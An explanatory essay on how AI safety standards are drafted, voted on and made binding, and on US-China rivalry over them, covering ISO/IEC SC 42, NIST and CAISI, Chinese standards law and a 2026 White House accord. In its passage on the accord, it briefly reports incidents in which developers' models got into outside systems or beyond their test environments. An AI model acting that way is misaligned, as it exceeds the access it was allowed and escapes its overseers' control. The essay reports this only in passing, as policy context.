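# AI safety standards and the competition between the United States and China

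## How AI standards are made and when they bind

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed documents that set requirements, methods or definitions for the people who build and use AI systems. Some cover how developers should manage risk, and others cover training data, testing, or the records that let outsiders check a developer's claims. Most are voluntary, but they still shape what companies do because lawmakers, regulators and buyers rely on them when they need a ready-made description of good practice.

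The United States and China both try to influence AI standards, at home and in international bodies. Some people hold that the United States has to lead, while Chinese officials argue for standards written under state guidance. Others think the contest is overstated, or would rather have the two countries share a set of safety standards. The practical question behind this disagreement is how the rivalry affects which safety practices become normal. Answering it requires some knowledge of how standards are made and what makes anyone follow them.

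### The basic terms, with a chatbot as the example

Suppose a company wants to sell a study chatbot to secondary schools, and the schools will buy it only if the company can show that the chatbot is safe.

The company might start by looking for a standard. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the international definition: "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The company may ignore a standard, such as a way to test chatbots published by a committee of engineers, but the state enforces a regulation, such as an education ministry's ban on chatbots that store pupils' names. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* makes the same distinction for trade in general.

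Next the company lists what could go wrong. The chatbot might give a pupil instructions for self-harm, or repeat one pupil's personal details to another. Staff estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, add filters or retrain the model, and keep checking the logs after launch. Repeating these steps and documenting them is called risk management.

Suppose the company's specification requires the chatbot to refuse at least 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in a fixed test set. Running that test and recording the result is verification, which means confirming by evidence that a product meets specified requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements suit the intended use. If the test set contains only polite English questions, but the pupils write slang in four languages, the chatbot can pass verification and fail validation. For a general-purpose chatbot, validation is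 much harder than verification because nobody can list in advance all the ways pupils will use it.

The schools may not want to take the company's word for any of this. Conformity assessment means testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a standard is met. The company can do some of it in-house or pay an independent body to do it. Assurance is broader and means the grounds for justified confidence that a system or organisation meets its claims. Those grounds may include a certificate, test results, incident records and the competence of whoever did the checking.

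In standards, trustworthiness has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that can be checked, and it covers properties such as safety, security, robustness and transparency. A chatbot that has never harmed a pupil would do badly on this definition if its maker kept no records.

Some of these activities are more mature than others. In 2024, under the Biden administration, NIST sorted AI topics by how ready they were for standardisation. It put terminology, risk-based management and methods for testing and evaluation in the top group, "urgently needed and ready", but warned that some sub-topics needed more study. It judged that conformity assessment and test datasets needed more scientific work first, and that techniques for explaining why a model gives a particular answer needed foundational research. NIST held topics back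 because, it said, a standard written ahead of the science can be unhelpful or even technically incoherent.

### Who writes the standards

The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation that also belongs to IEC through a US National Committee (ANSI, *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). China's member is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government body. In joint ISO and IEC committees, each country has one vote, however large its AI industry.

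The committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint technical committee on information technology (JTC 1). It first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), SC 42 had 49 participating members and 26 observers by September 2025, with more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. Participating members (P-members) must vote on drafts, while observers (O-members) may comment and attend meetings.

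Two other organisations with global reach write AI standards under different rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, with companies taking part in a lesser role. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individuals vote on some standards and companies on others. A government that meets resistance in one organisation can therefore take its proposal to another. The organisations overlap, however. ISO lists both the ITU and IEEE as category A liaisons of SC 42, along with the European Commission, Consumers International and the benchmarking group MLCommons. These liaisons can send experts, comment and propose new projects, but they cannot vote.

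NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that does measurement research and publishes guidance, including the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It does not regulate AI companies, and ANSI, not NIST, casts the American vote at ISO. In its 2024 plan, NIST described the federal government as one of many participants in a standards system that the private sector leads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of NIST.

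### Four kinds of standard

Much confusion about "AI safety standards" comes from treating unlike documents as one thing. For the school chatbot, at least four kinds are relevant.

- A terminology standard fixes the meaning of words, so that the company and the schools mean the same thing by "AI system" or "robustness". SC 42's is ISO/IEC 22989.
- A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes: who is responsible for risk, how often they review it, what they write down. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. A company can satisfy a standard of this kind and still ship a poor chatbot.
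- A requirements standard sets conditions that a product, service or organisation has to meet. One example is ISO/IEC 42006, which applies to the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.
- A test method standard describes how to measure something. ISO/IEC 24029-2, on checking the robustness of neural networks with formal mathematical methods, is of this kind. A test method need not include a pass mark.

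To judge directly whether the chatbot is good enough, the schools would need a requirements standard for the chatbot itself, together with a test method and a pass mark. The other documents help people reach that point. SC 42 has also published a good deal of guidance and many technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society, shows how long a standard can take to produce. SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to hold a ballot on starting the project (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The committee's business plan lists the finished text among the publications of the year to September 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after the proposal and more than two years before the standard was published.

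A project of this sort passes through the stages below. The periods and conditions come from the current edition of the Directives, the procedural rules that ISO and IEC now apply as a single set for the first time (ISO/IEC, 2026).

| Stage | Document | Period | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of P-members voting approve, and at least five of them name experts |
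| Preparatory | Working draft | Set by the project plan | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus of P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | 12-week ballot | The double voting test described below |
| Approval | Final draft | 6-week ballot | The same double test |
| Publication | International Standard | Within 6 weeks | Correction of errors only |

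The requirement that five countries provide experts applies to committees with 17 or more P-members, including SC 42. A country therefore cannot launch a project with its supporters' votes alone, because some of those supporters must also send experts to work on it.

Experts in a working group write the working draft. They serve in a personal capacity and proceed by consensus, without formal national votes. The committee draft then goes to the national bodies, which have their main chance to change the technical content at this stage. After the enquiry ballot, the working group answers the comments. If the draft has passed and needs no technical change, it can skip the approval stage and go to publication. In a final ballot, a country can accept or reject the text but cannot make a yes vote conditional on an amendment.

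A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is automatically cancelled unless it receives an extension, which is available once and lasts up to 12 months. A committee that cannot agree in time can turn to a lesser document, such as a Technical Specification, which needs only a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. ISO/IEC also allow competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, provided that neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. Two rival blocs could therefore each get a text with an ISO/IEC number if each won a two-thirds majority.

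### How many votes block a text

A draft passes the enquiry or approval ballot if two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second count can include more voters because, as ISO explains, every full member may vote at these stages, including countries that took no part in developing the standard.

If all 40 P-members of a committee vote and nobody else does, a draft needs at least 27 votes in favour to reach two-thirds. That condition alone would allow 13 votes against. But no more than a quarter of the votes, or 10, can be against, so 11 noes block the draft even if the other 29 countries, or 72.5 per cent, support it.

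The number of noes needed to block depends on how many countries vote. Abstentions do not count, so if eight of the 40 P-members abstain, nine noes are enough, because that is more than a quarter of the remaining 32 votes. Yes votes from outside the committee can raise the number. If all 40 P-members vote and 12 outside countries vote yes, the total is 52, and it takes 14 noes to exceed a quarter. Further outside support does not raise the number again, because 14 noes among 40 P-members already break the two-thirds condition.

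A negative vote is also excluded from the count if it comes without a technical comment. If two of the 11 countries voting no in the first case gave no technical reason, nine of the remaining 38 votes would be negative. That is less than a quarter, so the draft would pass. A delegation with a political objection therefore has a strong incentive to state it in technical terms.

If all 49 of SC 42's participating members voted, and no one else did, 13 votes against would block a standard. Neither the United States nor China could block one without 12 other members, and either would need 37 votes in favour to pass one over opposition. The rules favour texts that most countries can accept, which may be one reason why international AI standards tend to focus on process and vocabulary, where agreement is easier.

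### What the officers can do

Much is settled before the ballots, so the people who run the work have influence that ordinary members lack. But ISO and IEC require chairs, secretariats, convenors, project leaders and editors to act "in a purely international capacity", setting aside any national position, and the chair has no vote.

The chair decides whether a committee draft has consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", and the committee's leadership decides which interests count as important. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if that fails it may record the opposition and proceed, and the objectors may appeal. The chair can also skip the committee stage after consulting the secretariat and the people leading the project.

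One national body provides the secretariat, which prepares drafts for circulation, sets agendas, and proposes what to do after each round of comments. At least two P-members must object to that proposal to force a discussion at a meeting. The secretariat can also propose new projects, and it nominates the chair, whom the parent committee must approve by a two-thirds vote.

A convenor leads a working group, can bring in guest experts for up to two meetings, and may serve any number of three-year terms. The proposer of a standard also nominates the project's leader, so a country that proposes a standard and brings a first draft has a good chance that its own candidate will manage the text. The editor maintains and updates the text on the group's instructions.

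ANSI holds the secretariat of SC 42. ISO lists Wael William Diab, an American who has chaired the committee since its founding, as chair until the end of 2027. The rules limit a chair to nine years, so ANSI should get to nominate a successor, though the Directives encourage secretariats to look beyond their own country. Of the 17 current officer posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed in November 2024, Americans held three, including convenor of the working group on data. A Chinese expert held one, as convenor of the group on computational approaches. The group on trustworthiness had an Irish convenor, and Europeans held seven posts in all. This distribution shows that neither the United States nor China runs the committee's detailed work alone, though it doesn't show whether anyone used a post for national advantage.

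### GB, GB/T and the word *anquan*

China's national standards are either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. This division comes from the Standardization Law, whose 2017 revision took effect on 1 January 2018 and remains current, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. SESEC, a European standards project in Beijing, translated the law in *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017).

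Under Article 10, mandatory standards cover health, the safety of life and property, national security, environmental security and the "basic needs of economic and social management". The last category is broad. Under Article 25, nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, and violations can lead to civil, administrative or criminal liability. If a GB applied to the school chatbot, the chatbot would have to comply with it to be offered in China.

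The state only encourages companies to adopt a GB/T, but a company that publicly declares that it follows one is in effect bound by it. Article 27 requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, including recommended ones, and to make products and services that comply with them. Article 36 makes them civilly liable if those products or services do not comply.

A recommended standard can also become mandatory. In June 2026 SAC (国家标准委, 2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, and one of them, on fitting orthopaedic braces, will replace a recommended standard (GB/T) published two years earlier. Recommended AI standards could be made mandatory in the same way.

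The first item on the same list is a new mandatory standard for applications of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. SAC allowed 18 months for it, until the end of 2027. China's internet regulator is responsible for the standard, and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, handles the technical work. The named drafters are the telecoms company China Mobile, a state institute for electronics standards and the national centre for responding to network emergencies.

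The Chinese title calls these requirements for *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, and SAC's official English title uses "security". Elsewhere on the list, the same word appears in standards for saws, milling machines and farm trailers, where it clearly means protecting people from injury. English-speaking specialists often use "safety" for preventing harm that a system causes through accident or bad design, and "security" for protection against attackers. A Chinese *anquan* standard may cover either or both, and in official use the word also covers national security. Readers who judge by an English title can mistake a document on harmful outputs for one on hacking, or the reverse.

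### How a voluntary text gains force

International Standards start out voluntary but can become binding in several ways. ISO and IEC members may republish an international text as a national standard, which brings it under that country's legal system. In China, it could then become a recommended standard (GB/T) or the basis of a mandatory one (GB).

Legislators can make a standard compulsory by citing it in law, or they can use it as a safe harbour. The European Union does the latter with its harmonised standards, and presumes that a company following them complies with EU law. Standards can also affect licensing. If a chatbot needs a permit and the regulator accepts evidence in the form a standard describes, the company can still ignore the standard, but it may find it slow and expensive to persuade the regulator another way.

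Procurement can make a standard binding without legislation. If the schools write a standard into their tender, the winning bidder is bound to it by contract. Under Article 26 of the Chinese law that SESEC translated, the technical requirements for exported products and services are also those agreed in the contract. The standards that apply to a Chinese chatbot sold abroad may therefore depend more on what the foreign buyer asks for than on what Beijing requires at home.

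Certification adds commercial pressure. Once some suppliers hold a certificate, a buyer can treat its absence as a warning sign, and other suppliers may have to get one too. A certificate is only as useful as the standard behind it. A certificate for a management system shows the schools that the company has a procedure for handling risk, but it doesn't show them how the chatbot will answer.

The last route is through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article 2.4 of its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard and serves a listed aim, such as human safety or national security, is presumed not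 to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted. Article 5.4 has a similar rule for conformity assessment. These rules are the strongest legal reason for a country to want its own approach in an ISO or IEC standard, because other governments then have to explain any departure from it.

The rule has gaps that matter for AI. It does not oblige any government to regulate. It excludes the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, such as those of a ministry buying chatbots for state schools. It treats national security as a legitimate aim, which both Washington and Beijing could cite to depart from international standards. The agreement also covers only products. A talking toy with a chatbot inside is clearly a product, but a chatbot that pupils reach through a website looks more like a service, so the WTO's preference for international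 standards may not apply to it.

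## The case that the United States must lead AI standards

A country benefits from writing an international standard if governments have to justify any departure from it. Many people in Washington conclude from this that the United States must lead on AI standards, because otherwise China will. The China specialists Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a version of this argument in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Agarwal made a similar case in *The Silent Struggle*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, shortly before the second Trump administration took office in January 2025.

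### What a country gains by writing the standard

A company whose current practice becomes the standard has little to change, while its competitors may have to redesign products, repeat tests or pay for patents. The advocacy group Encode gives the DVD as an example. American, European and Japanese companies led work on the format in the 1990s, and Chinese manufacturers paid high royalties to make DVD players. In 1999 a coalition of Chinese manufacturers and government bodies began developing a rival format. It never sold well but gave the manufacturers enough bargaining power to win much lower royalties.

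AI safety standards, unlike disc formats, seldom depend on a patented technique, so most of a rival's burden would come from compliance. Suppose an education ministry adopts a Chinese list of forbidden topics as its test for school chatbots. A Chinese supplier would already have a model that passes, while an American supplier would have to decide whether to train a model to avoid the subject of Taiwan, and then defend that decision at home. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of Chinese rules to make exporting easier for Chinese companies and to bring American ones "costs, friction, and political dilemmas".

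Early choices can also be hard to undo. Agarwal argues that a voluntary standard becomes almost compulsory once leading companies adopt it or governments write it into law, because a company that departs from it may lose its market. The main example is 5G, where Agarwal credits Chinese influence over the standards with helping Huawei and ZTE dominate the market for network equipment. In September 2024, before anyone had a 6G network to sell, the ITU approved three 6G standards from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and China Telecom. They cover how this next generation of mobile networks will work with AI and virtual reality.

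The comparison with 5G probably overstates the danger of lock-in for AI models. A country that has put up one supplier's masts can't replace them cheaply, but a software company can often switch models in days. Lock-in is more plausible for testing procedures, because a regulator that has trained its inspectors and designed its forms for one method has good reason to keep it.

### The fear of Chinese standards in particular

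Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese officials have so far treated the safety of AI models mainly as a matter of regime security. For example, a set of safety tests from a think tank under China's industry ministry has a "content safety" category that covers sensitive politics, including territorial sovereignty and major national policies. A foreign developer who adopted all the tests would be checking for agreement with Beijing as well as for more ordinary hazards. But Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that other Chinese rules deal with problems that Americans also worry about, such as copyright in training data and content suitable for children. A foreign regulator could copy those rules without the political ones.

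Encode quotes the China analyst Tim Rühlig, who thinks only a tiny share of Chinese technical standards reflects authoritarian values. Rühlig worries that those few could have large effects as international standards, because people stop questioning a standard once they have built products on it. Encode's examples include ITU standards for facial recognition, which Chinese companies helped shape, and a 2019 Huawei proposal for new internet protocols that would have let governments cut off individual users. The ITU did not adopt the proposal.

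Chinese influence might also spread without any vote. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that the rapid adoption of cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could entrench Chinese standards even while the United States keeps its lead in the most capable systems. A start-up in Nairobi that builds on a Chinese model inherits the developer's choices about training data and which questions to refuse. Its engineers learn the model's tools and write tests to suit it. Other local companies may then build on Chinese models too, because those are what the available engineers know.

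This argument is weaker than it looks. A start-up that downloads a Chinese model can retrain it, and downloading it does not oblige the start-up to follow China's rules on registration and review. The download does spread habits and default settings, but these become a standard only if a government or standards body writes them down.

People who want American leadership also point to how hard the Chinese state works at standards. According to Encode, it emerged in 2021 that Chinese representatives in telecoms meetings had all been instructed to support Huawei's proposal, in breach of established practice. China held 19 leadership posts in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, which writes mobile network standards, compared with 12 for the United States. Chinese companies submitted 830 proposals on wired communications in 2019, more than the next three countries combined. Encode adds that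 local subsidies encouraged many poor proposals, so the total reflects China's effort more than its influence.

Most of this evidence comes from telecoms. An American chairs SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, so the United States already holds the kind of position that advocates of US leadership say it must win.

### Industry leads and government convenes

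Most advocates want the United States to lead through its existing system of voluntary standards. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and a White House budget office circular, A-119, federal agencies should rely on voluntary consensus standards as far as possible before writing their own. Companies send engineers to private standards organisations, negotiate a text and pay their own costs. NIST contributes measurement research and coordinates the agencies. It can also bring the parties together when industry moves too slowly in a field of national importance, and it counts AI as such a field.

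Agarwal credits this method with efficiency, collaboration and less duplicated work, and cites WiFi and USB as its successes. Those examples are good evidence for standards that let devices connect, which companies have a commercial reason to follow because buyers don't want a laptop that can't get online. Skipping a safety test doesn't make a chatbot work any worse on the day of sale, so the success of WiFi gives little reason to expect that companies will write demanding safety standards, or follow them, without someone checking.

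Industry-led standard-setting is also expensive for participants. Encode cites an estimate by the trade association USTelecom that a company spends $300,000 a year on each engineer who works full time on standards, or $900,000 over a three-year project. Large AI developers can easily afford this and Chinese competitors can draw on state grants, but most small companies and universities can't afford it. As a result, the largest firms lead the system in practice.

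### From the 2019 order to the AI Action Plan

American policy on AI standards began in earnest with Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, in which President Trump told NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in standards work. The Biden administration kept this approach and published a national standards strategy for emerging technologies in 2023. NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement again gave the private sector the leading role. In October 2024, NIST awarded the standards organisation ASTM International $15 million for a centre to support American participation in standards work abroad.

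In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's general mission had been to advance the science of AI safety. In its announcement, the department made CAISI the main government contact for companies that want their models tested, and told it to assess both American and foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence. The department also told CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI has since tested Chinese models and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative.

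CAISI kept the institute's work on dangers that the department called demonstrable, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The announcement did not mention discrimination or loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. CAISI could still study these, but they were no longer clearly part of its job.

A month later, the administration released the AI Action Plan, its general strategy for AI. In it, the administration complained that international bodies, including the United Nations, the ITU and the OECD, had too often promoted heavy regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The State and Commerce departments were to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and counter authoritarian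 influence.

The administration understood standards broadly. Its plan listed them among the things that America should export to allies, along with chips, models and software. It also argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Wong and Fedasiuk make the same point about Chinese open-weight models. The plan also went beyond markets. *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability research, model evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. But the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

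### The Accord and industry's own standards body

By September 2026 the leading American developers were planning their own standards body, having first wanted to create one with the government. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese journalist 李, summarises The Information's account of how that effort failed. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

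The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 15 September. The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's summary, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

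President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord runs to two pages, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

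1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
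4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer restores, in voluntary form, some of what the 2025 announcement left out. The accord's wording on break-ins reflects incidents that three signatories had recently disclosed, in which their models got into outside systems or beyond their test environments.

The accord most resembles a short management system standard. It isn't a technical standard, because it contains no test method or pass mark and no recognised standards body approved it. It also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor could find that all four layers work as described and still not know whether the model is safe enough to release. That depends on the thresholds inside the controls, which the signatories agreed to develop at regular meetings on standards and best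 practice.

In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into effect. It has four members, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, and is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversaw FINRA as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to give the six companies implicit approval for a self-regulatory body, while the force offers voluntary guidance and considers whether the government needs stronger powers.

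The task force has moved quickly since. On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). On this timetable, the companies will hire auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls the auditors are to assess.

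### Leading bodies that Washington distrusts

The Action Plan asks American officials to lead an organisation while treating it as a threat, which is hard to do. The voting rules in SC 42 make it harder. A delegation that mainly wants to prevent foreign regulation can block a draft with a dozen allies, but to get its own approach adopted it needs three-quarters of the committee, including many countries that don't want either the United States or China to dominate.

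Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that Washington is wary of multilateral bodies but consider this a mistake. They want it to take part and shape the rules rather than reject every international arrangement as a limit on sovereignty. They argue that even if China's diplomacy is mostly for show, it earns Beijing goodwill in developing countries while the United States stays away. Agarwal recommends working more closely with allies, sending more government experts to meetings, and offering developing countries rival standards so that they don't become dependent on China's. Agarwal also cites a July 2024 Commerce Department rule clarifying that American companies can join international standards work without breaching export controls.

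These replies are persuasive for ISO and IEC, where ANSI, a private organisation, represents the United States and official distrust matters less. They are weaker for the ITU, where governments are the members and ANSI cannot stand in for the US government if it is absent.

SAFA could offer a way round the problem. If the main American developers adopt common rules and sell their models worldwide, those rules may become normal practice without an international vote. But the WTO agreement does not require governments to base their regulations on a text from a group of American companies. Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the new body will need legitimacy among allies and should quickly give institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute a way to comment.

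### Money and staff

Even an industry-led system needs public scientists, because companies have an interest in tests that their own products pass. Encode wrote that in 2024 NIST had stopped hiring and filling gaps after budget cuts. More than 60 per cent of its facilities fell short of federal standards for building conditions, and poor facilities reduced its productivity by an estimated 20 per cent. On a budget of just over $1 billion, that loss is equivalent to roughly $200 million a year. NIST had spent $4.3 million over 12 years on university courses about standards. That is about $360,000 a year, little more than USTelecom's figure for a single engineer.

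CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would run CAISI for the time being. By November it was still tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Some of SAFA's planners also doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

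The end of publication may damage American leadership more than the small staff does. Foreign engineers can examine, repeat and adopt a test only if it is published, and they have less reason to trust a result that stays inside the White House.

Supporters of American leadership generally agree that money is short and want Congress to provide more. Encode asked for full funding for NIST and a foundation through which private donors could support its work. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Supporters could also reply that private companies can do much of the measurement. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemical risks meant for government agencies. FedScoop's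 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) attributes it to a partnership with "CAISSI", apparently the same centre as CAISI. Such benchmarks help, but someone without a stake in the results still has to judge whether they measure the right things.

### Safer practice or market share

A weak standard would satisfy CAISI's instruction to secure American dominance if every country adopted it. Wong and Fedasiuk emphasise commercial and diplomatic harms, and Agarwal adds espionage, data theft and dependence on Chinese supply chains. These are serious reasons to want other countries to choose American standards, but they don't show that a model built to those standards would be less likely to hurt people.

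Supporters of American leadership reply that gaining market share and improving safety support each other. Agarwal argues that standards promote values, and that American ones would promote openness, privacy, trust and security, while Chinese ones would promote state control and surveillance. A standard also has to be used before it can protect anyone, so market share is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it. This defence is fair in principle, but it depends on what the American standards require.

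It therefore matters who writes the standards. Nguyen, for the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety and choose who judges it. He expects them to concentrate on automated AI research, on cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and on whether people can control the systems, and to pay less attention to leaks of secrets or personal data and to harm to children. FINRA, by contrast, has thousands of members and an independent board that includes directors who represent the public interest. Nguyen wants a national laboratory and civil society groups to help decide what FINRA's counterpart for AI should measure.

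According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry for smaller developers, especially makers of open models, who may have little say in its rules. Its planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, but those developers could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. This is another example of the strategy of raising rivals' costs, though the rivals in this case may be American.

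Some commentators still prefer self-regulation to a federal agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing, which a regulator under White House control would not provide. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, but notes that questions remain.

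Some members of Congress want a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three such proposals. The strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would require models to meet government safety standards and would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This would give CAISI a safety mandate well beyond the one it received in 2025. The draft has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

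## China's case for state-guided standards

The American debate over AI standards is largely about how closely the government should supervise rules that companies write. In China the government's role is settled. Ministries decide what needs a standard, companies and research institutes do most of the drafting, and a state agency issues the text. Chinese officials argue that this system keeps AI safe and useful at home, and that other countries can benefit from what it produces.

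### The argument as Chinese officials make it

On 24 November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) told reporters that China was turning its industrial practice into "global public goods" by leading work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Sun Wei, an official in SAMR's standards department, spoke of giving the world "mature, replicable" Chinese solutions (王, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, 2026).

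The reasoning is that China already uses AI in a great many factories, warehouses and city services, so its companies meet practical problems early. Once they write a solution into a standard, others can use it without repeating the trial and error. Sun's example was a China-led international standard on data quality. The China National Radio report *我国扎实推进人工智能国际标准化工作 上半年人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (王, 2026) quotes Sun as saying that the EU had adopted it as an important basis for assessing compliance.

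The SAMR has published foreign-language versions of 15 national AI standards, and it says openly that one aim is to cut certification costs for Chinese companies that export models and computing power. A tested Chinese method may well help a Vietnamese factory, but it also helps the Chinese supplier that already follows it.

Chinese officials also argue that developing countries have had too little say in rules written mainly by richer ones. The Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese foreign policy statement of October 2023, calls for giving developing countries more representation, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 partly for this reason. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* gives the complaint independent support. It observes that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time for standards work, while large technology companies have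 disproportionate influence over committees.

Poorer members of SC 42 have the same vote as rich ones, but voting on a finished draft gives a country less influence than having engineers at the meetings where it is written. China's remedy only partly addresses this, because a ready-made Chinese standard saves a poorer country the expense of writing its own but gives it no say over the contents.

Chinese planners have also considered national advantage. In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, Zhu (2024) cites a 2018 white paper in which a state standards institute described the early stage of international AI standards as a chance for China to become a leader if it moved fast. Zhu explains that Western countries had long dominated the institutions of economic and financial governance, but those for AI did not yet exist.

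The last argument in the Chinese case is speed, because a committee can revise a document every year and a legislature can rarely revise a law that often. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in each of the past three years, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Dong Jian, a main drafter of China's 2024 plan for AI standards, told state television that safety standards can draw technical red lines and secure a minimum level of safety (环球网's *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读* (2024)). SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) recorded that many experts in a Chinese working group on trustworthy AI wanted the law to set the boundaries and industry self-discipline to do much of the rest. Their position supports keeping laws short, but it still requires a law.

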